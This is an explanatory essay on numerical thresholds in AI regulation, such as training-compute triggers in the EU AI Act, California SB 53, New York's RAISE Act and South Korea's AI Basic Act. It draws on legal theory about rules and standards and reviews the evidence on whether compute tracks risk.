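# Rigid thresholds in AI regulation: compute triggers, evaluation cut-offs and the case for discretion

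## What is a proxy threshold, and why do laws use them?

A proxy threshold is a number at which someone's legal position changes, set on a quantity officials can measure because they can't measure the one they care about. For example, legislators want voters to have some maturity of judgment, but the public wouldn't trust a test of maturity, and birth dates are easy to check, so most countries set the voting age at eighteen.

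Several AI laws and company safety policies now use proxy thresholds. The best-known proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The other common proxy is a model's result on a test of what it can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. A threshold on such a result is called an evaluation cut-off. Both proxies stand in for the risk that a model might help to cause serious harm, which nobody can measure directly. Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about such thresholds long before anyone trained a large model, mostly using examples such as speed limits, rules about dogs in restaurants and filing deadlines.

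### A line that fits most of the time

*Thinking Like a Lawyer*, a 2009 book by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, describes a careful driver with a spotless record who drives a well-kept car at 70 miles an hour on a dry, empty road where the limit is 55. A police officer pulls the car over. The driver points out, correctly, that the limit exists to keep people safe and that nobody was in danger, but still gets a ticket.

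Few people would think the officer had made a mistake, yet the driver is right about the limit's purpose. The limit of 55 rests on a generalisation that driving faster than that on this road is usually dangerous. The limit catches the careful driver on Sunday, and it misses a nervous beginner who does 54 in heavy rain. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive where it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive where it misses cases within its purpose. Many rules are both. A minimum driving age of sixteen, as Schauer (1991) observes in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it.

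A law can state its purpose directly instead of using a proxy, as Montana's did when the state replaced its numerical speed limits with a requirement that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges disagreed widely about what this meant. Enforcement varied so much that drivers could not tell how fast they were allowed to go, and in 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck the provision down as too vague.

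American securities law has a closer parallel to the AI thresholds. Regulators want to stop company insiders from trading on information that the public lacks, but it is hard to prove what an insider knew on a given day. Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act removes the need for that proof by relying on dates and shareholdings, which a court can check. An officer, a director or a holder of at least 10 percent of the shares who buys and sells the company's stock within six months must hand over the profit, even if they knew nothing useful. Someone with a real secret who falls outside the definition of an insider escapes this provision, though perhaps not others.

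### Why officials follow a rule that gives the wrong answer

The general account behind these examples comes from an earlier book, Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy diners. This generalisation is only probabilistic, since many dogs are quiet and many annoyances have nothing to do with dogs. If a well-behaved dog arrives, a manager who admits it because it wouldn't bother anyone is treating the ban as a rule of thumb. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, which aims at the best result in each case and sets the generalisation aside whenever it would lead to a different one. A manager who turns the dog away because it is a dog is making a rule-based decision. For that manager the generalisation is what Schauer calls entrenched, meaning that it gives a reason to act even where following it doesn't serve its purpose.

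On this account, entrenchment is what makes something a rule. If an official may set a number aside whenever the purpose points the other way, the number has no force of its own, and the official might as well consult the purpose directly. Careful drafting can therefore reduce over- and under-inclusion but cannot eliminate them and still leave a rule. In *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, an essay in Schauer's memory, Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) credit him with showing how law draws bright lines through a messy, probabilistic world.

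In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a statute that required holders of certain land claims to file for renewal each year "prior to December 31". Locke filed on December 31, one day late. Virtually everyone, including the justices, could see that Congress had meant "on or before". Six justices still held Locke to the text, because they thought the question of whether courts should rewrite even plainly mistaken deadlines mattered more than the merits of one claim. This deadline had a cliff, meaning that a tiny change in the proxy brought a large change in legal consequences. Income tax brackets usually do not have one, because a taxpayer who earns a dollar over a bracket's limit pays the higher rate only on that dollar.

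Thresholds that are hard to amend also become outdated. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases over more than twenty dollars, which was a substantial sum in 1791. The limit was meant to reserve juries for disputes that mattered, but it has never been raised, and inflation has long since defeated that purpose.

Officials find it easier to exempt a case from a rule than to extend the rule to a case it doesn't cover. A waiter who lets in a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign is using a little discretion, but one who relies on the same sign to turn away a customer with a pig or a bear seems to be inventing a new rule. Schauer cautions that this difference depends partly on whether one thinks the wrongful use of official power is worse than the wrongful failure to use it. Still, most legal systems share the waiter's instinct. This is awkward for any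 threshold meant to catch dangerous things, because officials can easily excuse a harmless case above the line but seem to overreach when they act on a harmful one below it.

Schauer defends rules that fit some cases badly by comparing the mistakes they cause with the mistakes people would make without them, through bias, ignorance, incompetence or confusion. *Playing by the Rules* describes a trade-off between the two. Officials with more freedom to correct the rule's mistakes will make more of their own, while tighter control over officials leaves more of the rule's mistakes uncorrected. An imperfect rule is therefore justified where lawmakers fear the officials' errors more than the rule's. The case for a rigid number depends on who would otherwise decide. It is strong when the alternative is an agency with few experts and a history of favouritism, and much weaker when the agency is competent.

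### What it costs to write a rule and to apply a standard

Besides trust, cost affects the choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses that choice in economic terms. A rule specifies in advance which facts decide the outcome ("do not exceed 55 miles per hour"). A standard leaves a decision-maker to judge what is reasonable in the case ("drive prudently"). For Kaplow, the difference is when someone works out how fast is too fast. Lawmakers setting a rule do this once, before anyone drives. Under a standard, drivers guess beforehand and a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, and standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

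The number of cases matters a great deal, because the cost of writing a law arises once and the cost of applying it arises in every case. In an invented example, a regulator spends $2,000,000 on the studies behind a rule, and each case under it costs $5,000, since someone only has to check a number. A standard costs $200,000 to write, but each case costs $95,000 in lawyers, experts and officials' time.

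| Number of cases | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,025,000 | $675,000 |
| 20 | $2,100,000 | $2,100,000 |
| 100 | $2,500,000 | $9,700,000 |

The break-even point is the extra writing cost divided by the saving per case: $1,800,000 ÷ $90,000 = 20 cases.

Mistakes also affect the comparison. If a wrong decision does $300,000 of damage, and the rule gets 10 percent of cases wrong while the standard gets 4 percent wrong, errors add $30,000 to the average cost of a case under the rule and $12,000 under the standard. The break-even point then rises from 20 cases to 25, and the rule is still much cheaper if the cases are numerous and alike. If the cases differ so much that the rule gets 40 percent wrong, each one costs $125,000 under the rule and $107,000 under the standard, and the rule never recovers the cost of writing it, however many cases there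 are.

Speeding produces enormous numbers of near-identical cases. There are far fewer of the most advanced AI models, and each generation differs from the last, so this half of Kaplow's reasoning favours standards more than the popularity of compute thresholds would suggest. The other half supports numerical thresholds, because people adjust their conduct to a law only if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer planning an expensive training run can add up the operations in advance, but it cannot know what a court will later call reasonable.

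*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this question of timing from the question of detail. Rules need not be crude, although many are and people often treat crudeness as part of what a rule is. A table of speed limits by road, weather, vehicle and driver's experience would still be a rule, and it would suit the circumstances more often than a single limit of 55. A court that judged whether driving was "prudent" by speed alone would be as crude as that single limit. A standard fits better than a rule only if the person applying it examines more of the facts.

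### Other reasons for bright lines, and Sunstein's objections

The first reason people usually give for preferring a number is that it gives notice, meaning that people can know where they stand before they act. Montana's experience supports this. A number is also quick to check, and nobody can weigh every relevant fact every time.

Equal treatment is a weaker reason for using thresholds than it seems. Everyone on the road faces the same limit of 55, but a careful driver and a reckless one both doing 70 have only their speed in common. In *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law*, Covey (2016) discusses American criminal sentencing, which Congress moved from broad judicial discretion towards numerical guidelines in the 1980s. Covey argues that treating like cases alike conflicts with treating different cases differently, so any gain in uniformity sacrifices some proportionality.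 Schauer is also unpersuaded by the fairness argument. In a review of Schauer's book, *Playing By the Rules*, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew (1994) reports that Schauer also finds predictability an insufficient reason on its own, since people could get much of it from rules that officials remain free to revise.

Schauer does value rules as a way to control power. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" decides what counts as safe, whereas a speed limit of 55 leaves that decision to whoever set the limit. In *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, a reply to Schauer, Gavison (1991) agrees that an important function of rules is to limit powers and divide responsibility. This reason applies with some force to AI, where, without a numerical threshold, an official may have wide freedom to hold back one company's product and approve another's.

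Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, adds that rules let people who disagree about much else agree on what the law is. Two legislators with opposite theories of why AI is dangerous can vote for the same threshold. Sunstein also reviews the main objections to rules. One is that they are too conservative, as the twenty-dollar jury threshold suggests. Another is that they are too blunt for the variety of human affairs, as the speeding driver complains.

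The remaining objection is that a rule only looks neutral, because interpreting it requires contested political and moral judgments. This applies even to numerical rules, since the words around the number still need interpreting. In 2005 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an enormous floating dredge in Boston Harbor was a "vessel", which determined whether an injured worker could sue for negligence. A compute threshold gives an exact figure, but someone must still decide which operations count as training.

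Sunstein still sees a place for rules, and one remedy in the article is to let officials and citizens soften a rule's hard edges in legitimate ways. This already happens informally on American roads, where many drivers treat a 55 mph limit as permission to drive 64 because the police seldom stop anyone less than 10 mph over. The sharp cut-off remains, but it is 9 mph higher and unposted.

### Three degrees of rigidity

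The harm a badly placed threshold does depends on what happens when someone crosses it. For example, three statutes could each use the figure 55 and treat the Sunday driver differently.

Under a rigid threshold, the outcome depends only on the number. If the speed limit is 55, anyone driving faster has committed the offence, whatever the weather. The US constitutional requirement that a president be at least thirty-five works the same way, and nobody seriously proposes an exception for a gifted candidate of thirty-two.

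A threshold can also create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. For example, a court would presume that anyone driving above 55 mph was driving dangerously, but a driver could rebut this with the weather report and the car's service record. An equally safe driver who has no records, or who can't take a day off for the hearing, would lose. The threshold still sets the default outcome, and the people it wrongly catches bear the burden of correcting it.

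Under the last, the number only triggers a closer look. A reading above 55 prompts an officer to follow the car for a mile and judge the driving. DeCew reads Schauer as holding that rules work best here, where they settle which cases reach a decision-maker's agenda and leave the outcome open. This approach requires someone competent to take the closer look.

Schauer treats such distinctions as points on a continuum, and courts can move a law along it. In 1892 the Supreme Court considered a flat ban on paying a foreign worker's passage, which a church had broken by bringing over its new pastor. The Court refused to apply the ban to the church because Congress had been aiming at bulk imports of cheap labour. The ban was worded as strictly as the deadline in *Locke*, but the Court treated it more like a presumption. Schauer thinks judges in modern legal systems often do roughly the same, following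 a rule even when they believe it gives a poor result and overriding it only when the reasons are particularly strong.

The jump in consequences at the line usually shrinks from one version to the next, since an hour of an officer's attention burdens a driver less than a conviction. But if the closer look took a year and kept the car in the garage, most drivers would treat the 55 threshold as a ban. All three versions also miss the beginner doing 54 in the rain, just as the speed limit did. Softening the consequences above a line corrects only over-inclusion. To reach the dangerous cases below it, a law has to give someone the power to look there as well.

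## Which AI rules turn on a number, and where did the numbers come from?

Few AI laws use a numerical threshold. Most impose duties on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, whatever the size of the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law. A handful of statutes do use training compute, but they cover the companies that build the most powerful models.

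The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Number | What crossing it triggers | Does the number decide, presume or start a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Presumes |
| European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Presumes, but does not bind developers |
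| European Commission guidelines, modified models | More than one third of the original model's training compute | The company that made the changes takes on a developer's duties for them | Presumes, but does not bind developers |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A public report with each release, reports of safety incidents | Decides |
| California SB 53, upper tier | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Decides |
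| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same two tests as California | Similar duties, faster incident reports, a filing and a fee for large developers | Decides |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two conditions that need judgment | Risk assessment results and a risk-management system, submitted to the science minister | Starts a review |

People often mistake these training totals for speeds, because chip makers use the near-identical abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, wrongly described the American threshold as 100 septillion calculations each second. No computer comes near that speed, but a total of 10^26 operations is within reach. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform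 that many, and 20,000 such chips at full speed would take 58 days.

### A presumption in Europe

The AI Act has a category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The legal test is a standard, under which a model belongs in the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To make this standard usable, Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer may argue otherwise, and the Commission may designate models below that threshold.

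A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips long before training ends, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. The developer must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. A company that releases its model under an open licence is normally exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if the model falls into this category.

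These duties have been legally binding since August 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk uses, among other changes. The amendments kept the 10^25 figure in Article 51(2), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

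The Act also puts lighter duties on all general-purpose models, without setting a numerical threshold for them. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which doesn't help a small company work out whether it is covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer 10^23 FLOP as an "indicative criterion".

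The Commission explained how it arrived at 10^23 FLOP, which is unusual in this field. The number reflects both arithmetic and a judgement about whom the law should cover. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, should count as general if it learned from a large amount of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure can stand in for both. Training a billion-parameter model on a lot of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, when its list of reference models included several below 10^23. It updated the number after noticing that academic groups and research non-profits had built those smaller models purely for research, and deciding that they didn't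 represent what the Act was for.

The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rule of thumb, in Schauer's sense. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. The model is at ten times the threshold and generates text, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

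The one-third threshold applies to companies that train someone else's model further. The Commission says it made the threshold relative because the same extra training data takes more compute on a big model than on a small one, so a fixed figure would treat the two differently. It gives less explanation for choosing a third, saying only that it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

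Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model can face a lower threshold if it doesn't know how much compute the original training used. Suppose the original model took 9×10^25 FLOP to train. A company that knows this figure becomes responsible as a provider once its own training passes a third of it, 3×10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3×10^24, which is nine times lower.

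### Fixed lines in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It defines a "frontier model" as one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 has no procedure for a developer to show that a model above this threshold is harmless, or for the state to cover a dangerous model below it.

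Crossing the threshold brings fairly light obligations. Each time a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report that gives, for example, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

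A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe the thresholds the company has set for dangerous capabilities.

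Together, the two tests can produce odd results. Suppose a start-up with $400 million in revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, while the largest model of a company with $50 billion in revenue took 9×10^25. Under California's SB 53, the start-up must produce the short report and any incident reports, and the larger company has no obligations. European law would presume that both models carry systemic risk. Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to handle paperwork, and legislators said they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded in the statute's findings that such companies might eventually build models that pose catastrophic risk, and that California might then need another law.

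New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

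New York is still stricter than California in some respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that supervises them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model.

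Both state laws face some political risk. Alston & Bird reports that the US Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, as a presidential order had directed in December 2025, and says the task force may challenge state laws like these.

### One condition out of three in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists three conditions that must all be met before the duty to manage the risks of very large models applies. The system must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, apply cutting-edge technology, and be likely to have a wide and significant impact on fundamental rights. Someone therefore still has to judge the last two conditions for any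 system that meets the compute threshold. Systems below the threshold are exempt from the duty, whereas the threshold in the EU AI Act does not exclude every model below it.

Enforcement is light. The Ministry of Science and ICT has promised a grace period of at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company would owe it only after ignoring an order to correct the problem (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

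Jie also reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met the criteria. This is a little surprising, because Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public clues, had put Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, at several times 10^26. Officials may have thought Grok 3 failed one of the other two conditions, although months earlier The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* had reported that no model met the compute standard itself. Companies seldom publish their totals, so a regulator that relies on official figures may not know which companies have crossed its threshold.

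### Who picked 10^25 and 10^26

The American number goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was much lower, at 10^23. The order didn't explain either figure. The biology threshold was probably lower because officials worried about help with designing dangerous pathogens, which a specialised model might offer at a fraction of the size of a general chatbot. Both numbers were placeholders until the department wrote its own definitions.

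The order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, well above the models then on the market, so it asked companies to report only when they trained much larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Nearly a year after the order, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached 10^26.

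In December 2023, European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The Commission's FAQ on the Act said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The US threshold was set higher, so that it would cover only the models that came after them.

Both figures thus describe where a model stands relative to others. Neither came from a finding that models become dangerous at a certain amount of compute, and nobody had such a finding. The closest thing to an official defence came from Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, an earlier bill. In a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he called 10^26 "a clear way to exclude" many models that, on current evidence, lacked the ability to cause critical harm. This is a reason not to set the threshold below the compute used for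 models already tested, but it doesn't show that 10^26 is low enough to catch the first dangerous one.

SB 1047 combined the compute threshold with a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million. It would have required far more of developers than SB 53 does today, including taking reasonable care to prevent critical harms and being able to shut a model down completely, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law that looked only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

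President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but its 10^26 compute threshold, which Biden's officials meant as a stopgap, has become a common definition of the frontier. California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Korean decree all use it. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Korean decree followed a US national security memorandum. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold to define which countries host a frontier developer. Neither France nor Canada qualifies, because Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

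Newsom's signing of SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his veto of SB 1047 if one takes the veto message at face value. The new law uses the same 10^26 threshold and still leaves out small specialised models. The main difference is that it requires developers above the threshold to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits for failing to take care. Perhaps Newsom always objected less to the number than to the legal consequences attached to it.

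### Is the line arbitrary?

Critics attacked these thresholds as arbitrary from the start. The best-known complaint came from Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, on a podcast in the summer of 2024. He asked about the 10^26 threshold, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" He also thought legislators were wrong to expect only a few big model makers, who could meet any requirement.

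Horowitz's cancer example raises a fair worry about over-inclusion, but how serious the worry is depends on what the threshold triggers. The example would be a strong argument against a ban on models above 10^26 operations, but Biden's order only required developers to report such models to the Commerce Department. SB 1047 is a harder case, since the threat of a lawsuit might make a company hesitate to release a useful model. SB 53 would not apply to a model built purely for cancer research, whatever its size, because it covers only general-purpose models. The American rule most likely to cover such a model was one Horowitz didn't mention, the order's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological data such as protein sequences. It was set at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

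Defenders of thresholds usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that any line is arbitrary at its margin. A model trained with 1.01×10^26 operations is no more dangerous than one trained with 0.99×10^26, but rejecting thresholds on that basis would also rule out voting ages and speed limits. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told ABC News that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but that this is a poor argument for doing nothing.

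The reply is correct, but it only justifies having a line somewhere and doesn't help anyone choose between 10^25 and 10^26. The European and American lines differ by a factor of ten, which is too much to treat as marginal, and in 2023 that difference determined whether GPT-4 would be regulated. People who disagree about whether the voting age should be sixteen or eighteen can argue about what sixteen-year-olds are like. To settle the AI question that way, they would need to know what models gain between 10^25 and 10^26, and whether those gains are worrying.

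The reply also doesn't address the complaint that regulators are measuring the wrong thing. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, accepted that people had proposed the metric in good faith but thought it was already becoming obsolete, because developers were getting more out of smaller models. If they are right, a compute threshold would catch the wrong models wherever regulators set it. Aguirre answered that compute is "sort of the best thing we have". That may be enough to justify asking a company for a report, but a rule that held a model back would need better evidence that compute tracks danger.

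## How well does training compute track danger?

Nobody has measured how danger rises with training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain the case for using compute as a proxy. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They favour compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because none of these correlations is perfect.

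### Compute and prediction error

Most of the training compute for a language model has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model's parameters are repeatedly adjusted to better predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Researchers call the error in these predictions the loss. When they train larger and larger models by the same method, the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. The curve is roughly L = A × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and b are constants that depend on the method.

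If the scaling exponent b is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP therefore cuts the loss by 11 percent, and going on to 10^27 cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent.

The link between training compute and performance is the best-supported part of the argument for compute thresholds, but each scaling curve holds only for one training method. In 2022, for example, DeepMind got better performance from the same compute by changing the ratio of training data to parameters. The curves are also smooth, so scaling laws give a legislator no reason to prefer a threshold of 10^25 operations to one of 10^26.

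### Prediction error and capability

The worry about a model is what it can do besides predicting text, and models with lower loss at this task generally do better on tests of other skills. tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that Meta's Llama 3 models show this unusually clearly. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve between them.

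Epoch AI puts the training compute of three of these models at 7.2×10^23, 6.3×10^24 and 3.8×10^25 FLOP. They score about 115, 125 and 128 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The three models' scores rose with compute, but only by about three points for the last sixfold increase.

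Epoch AI has also tried estimating compute from test scores, using models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is respectable for models spanning a roughly fiftyfold range, but not precise enough to classify models close to a threshold. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which would have put the model on the wrong side of the European threshold.

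Predicting a particular ability is harder still. On some tasks, models have got worse as their loss improved, although on some of those they got better again with more scale. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how people measure them. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 11 percent of attempts, while one that does so 95 percent of the time finishes about 60 percent. The underlying skill improved smoothly, but the completion rate jumped. If the task is breaking into a computer network, the danger depends on the completion rate.

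### Capability and harm

The evidence is thinnest on the link between a model's capability and the harm it causes. Heim and Koessler point out that this harm depends on whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, how many people have the will and the means to misuse it, and how well a society copes with attacks and accidents. Training compute does not measure any of these. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, since better models make fewer mistakes and are harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell whether it adds more risk than it removes.

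Sara Hooker adds that two models can take the same compute to train and pose very different risks if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold for biological models in Biden's order sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models.

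Other fields have better evidence for their thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, compares compute with low birth weight, which doctors use as a warning sign because its relation to harm is direct and well documented. AI has no comparable measure. In one of the few recent measurements, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but four months is a short time, and the measurement wouldn't detect a growing risk of a rare, enormous attack.

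### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler's case for compute is mostly practical. A regulator who wants security measures in place during training needs to know which models to worry about before training starts, when there are no test scores. Compute can be estimated that early because companies plan large runs carefully. Outsiders can check it too, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

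They conclude that compute should work only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should decide most of what the developer has to do next. Developers should be able to drop any precautions they took because of the threshold if these prove unnecessary. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom's veto, adds that without some cheap filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which would be worse for small companies than a compute threshold.

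In a July 2024 essay, Hooker argues that compute thresholds pick out the wrong models. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. BLOOM, with 176 billion, did worse than a Cohere model with under 5 percent as many. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Hooker also argues that researchers can't predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Hooker recommends a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, combined with several measures of performance.

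Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the threshold's purpose, which is partly right. Falcon 180B came out seven months before Llama 3 8B, and BLOOM is older still, so comparing either with Llama 3 8B mostly shows that newer methods beat older ones. A filter meant to catch the most advanced current models does little harm by also catching a large, outdated one. It would be more serious if small new models could match large new ones, but the evidence for that was limited in 2024.

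In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasted compute thresholds with American bank regulation, which gets stricter as banks grow. Banks want to grow despite the stricter rules, but compute is a cost, and companies try to cut costs even without a law to avoid. Ball thought this left regulators with two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the largest models, they would cover only a few big companies, which already tested their models, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26 operations, falling compute prices would eventually push much of the industry over it. Ball would have kept compute thresholds for reporting at most.

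The two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Heim and Koessler also wanted compute to trigger scrutiny and little else, and they expected efficiency gains to weaken it as a proxy "over an extended period". But in September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the relationship between compute and capability changed within about a year.

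### More capability from the same compute

Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, though researchers disagree about how fast this happens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the best-known estimate, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that estimate, the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

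Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which leaves out models that learned from larger ones, found gains of four to eight times a year, depending on the model family and the measure of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that studies catastrophic risk from AI, estimated that the training compute needed to match earlier models fell 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 times a year, counting all training compute, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

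These rates make a large difference to a fixed threshold. A capability that required 10^25 FLOP three years ago would now require about 5×10^23 if the requirement halves every 8.4 months, or 10^22 if it falls tenfold a year. The latter is below even the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

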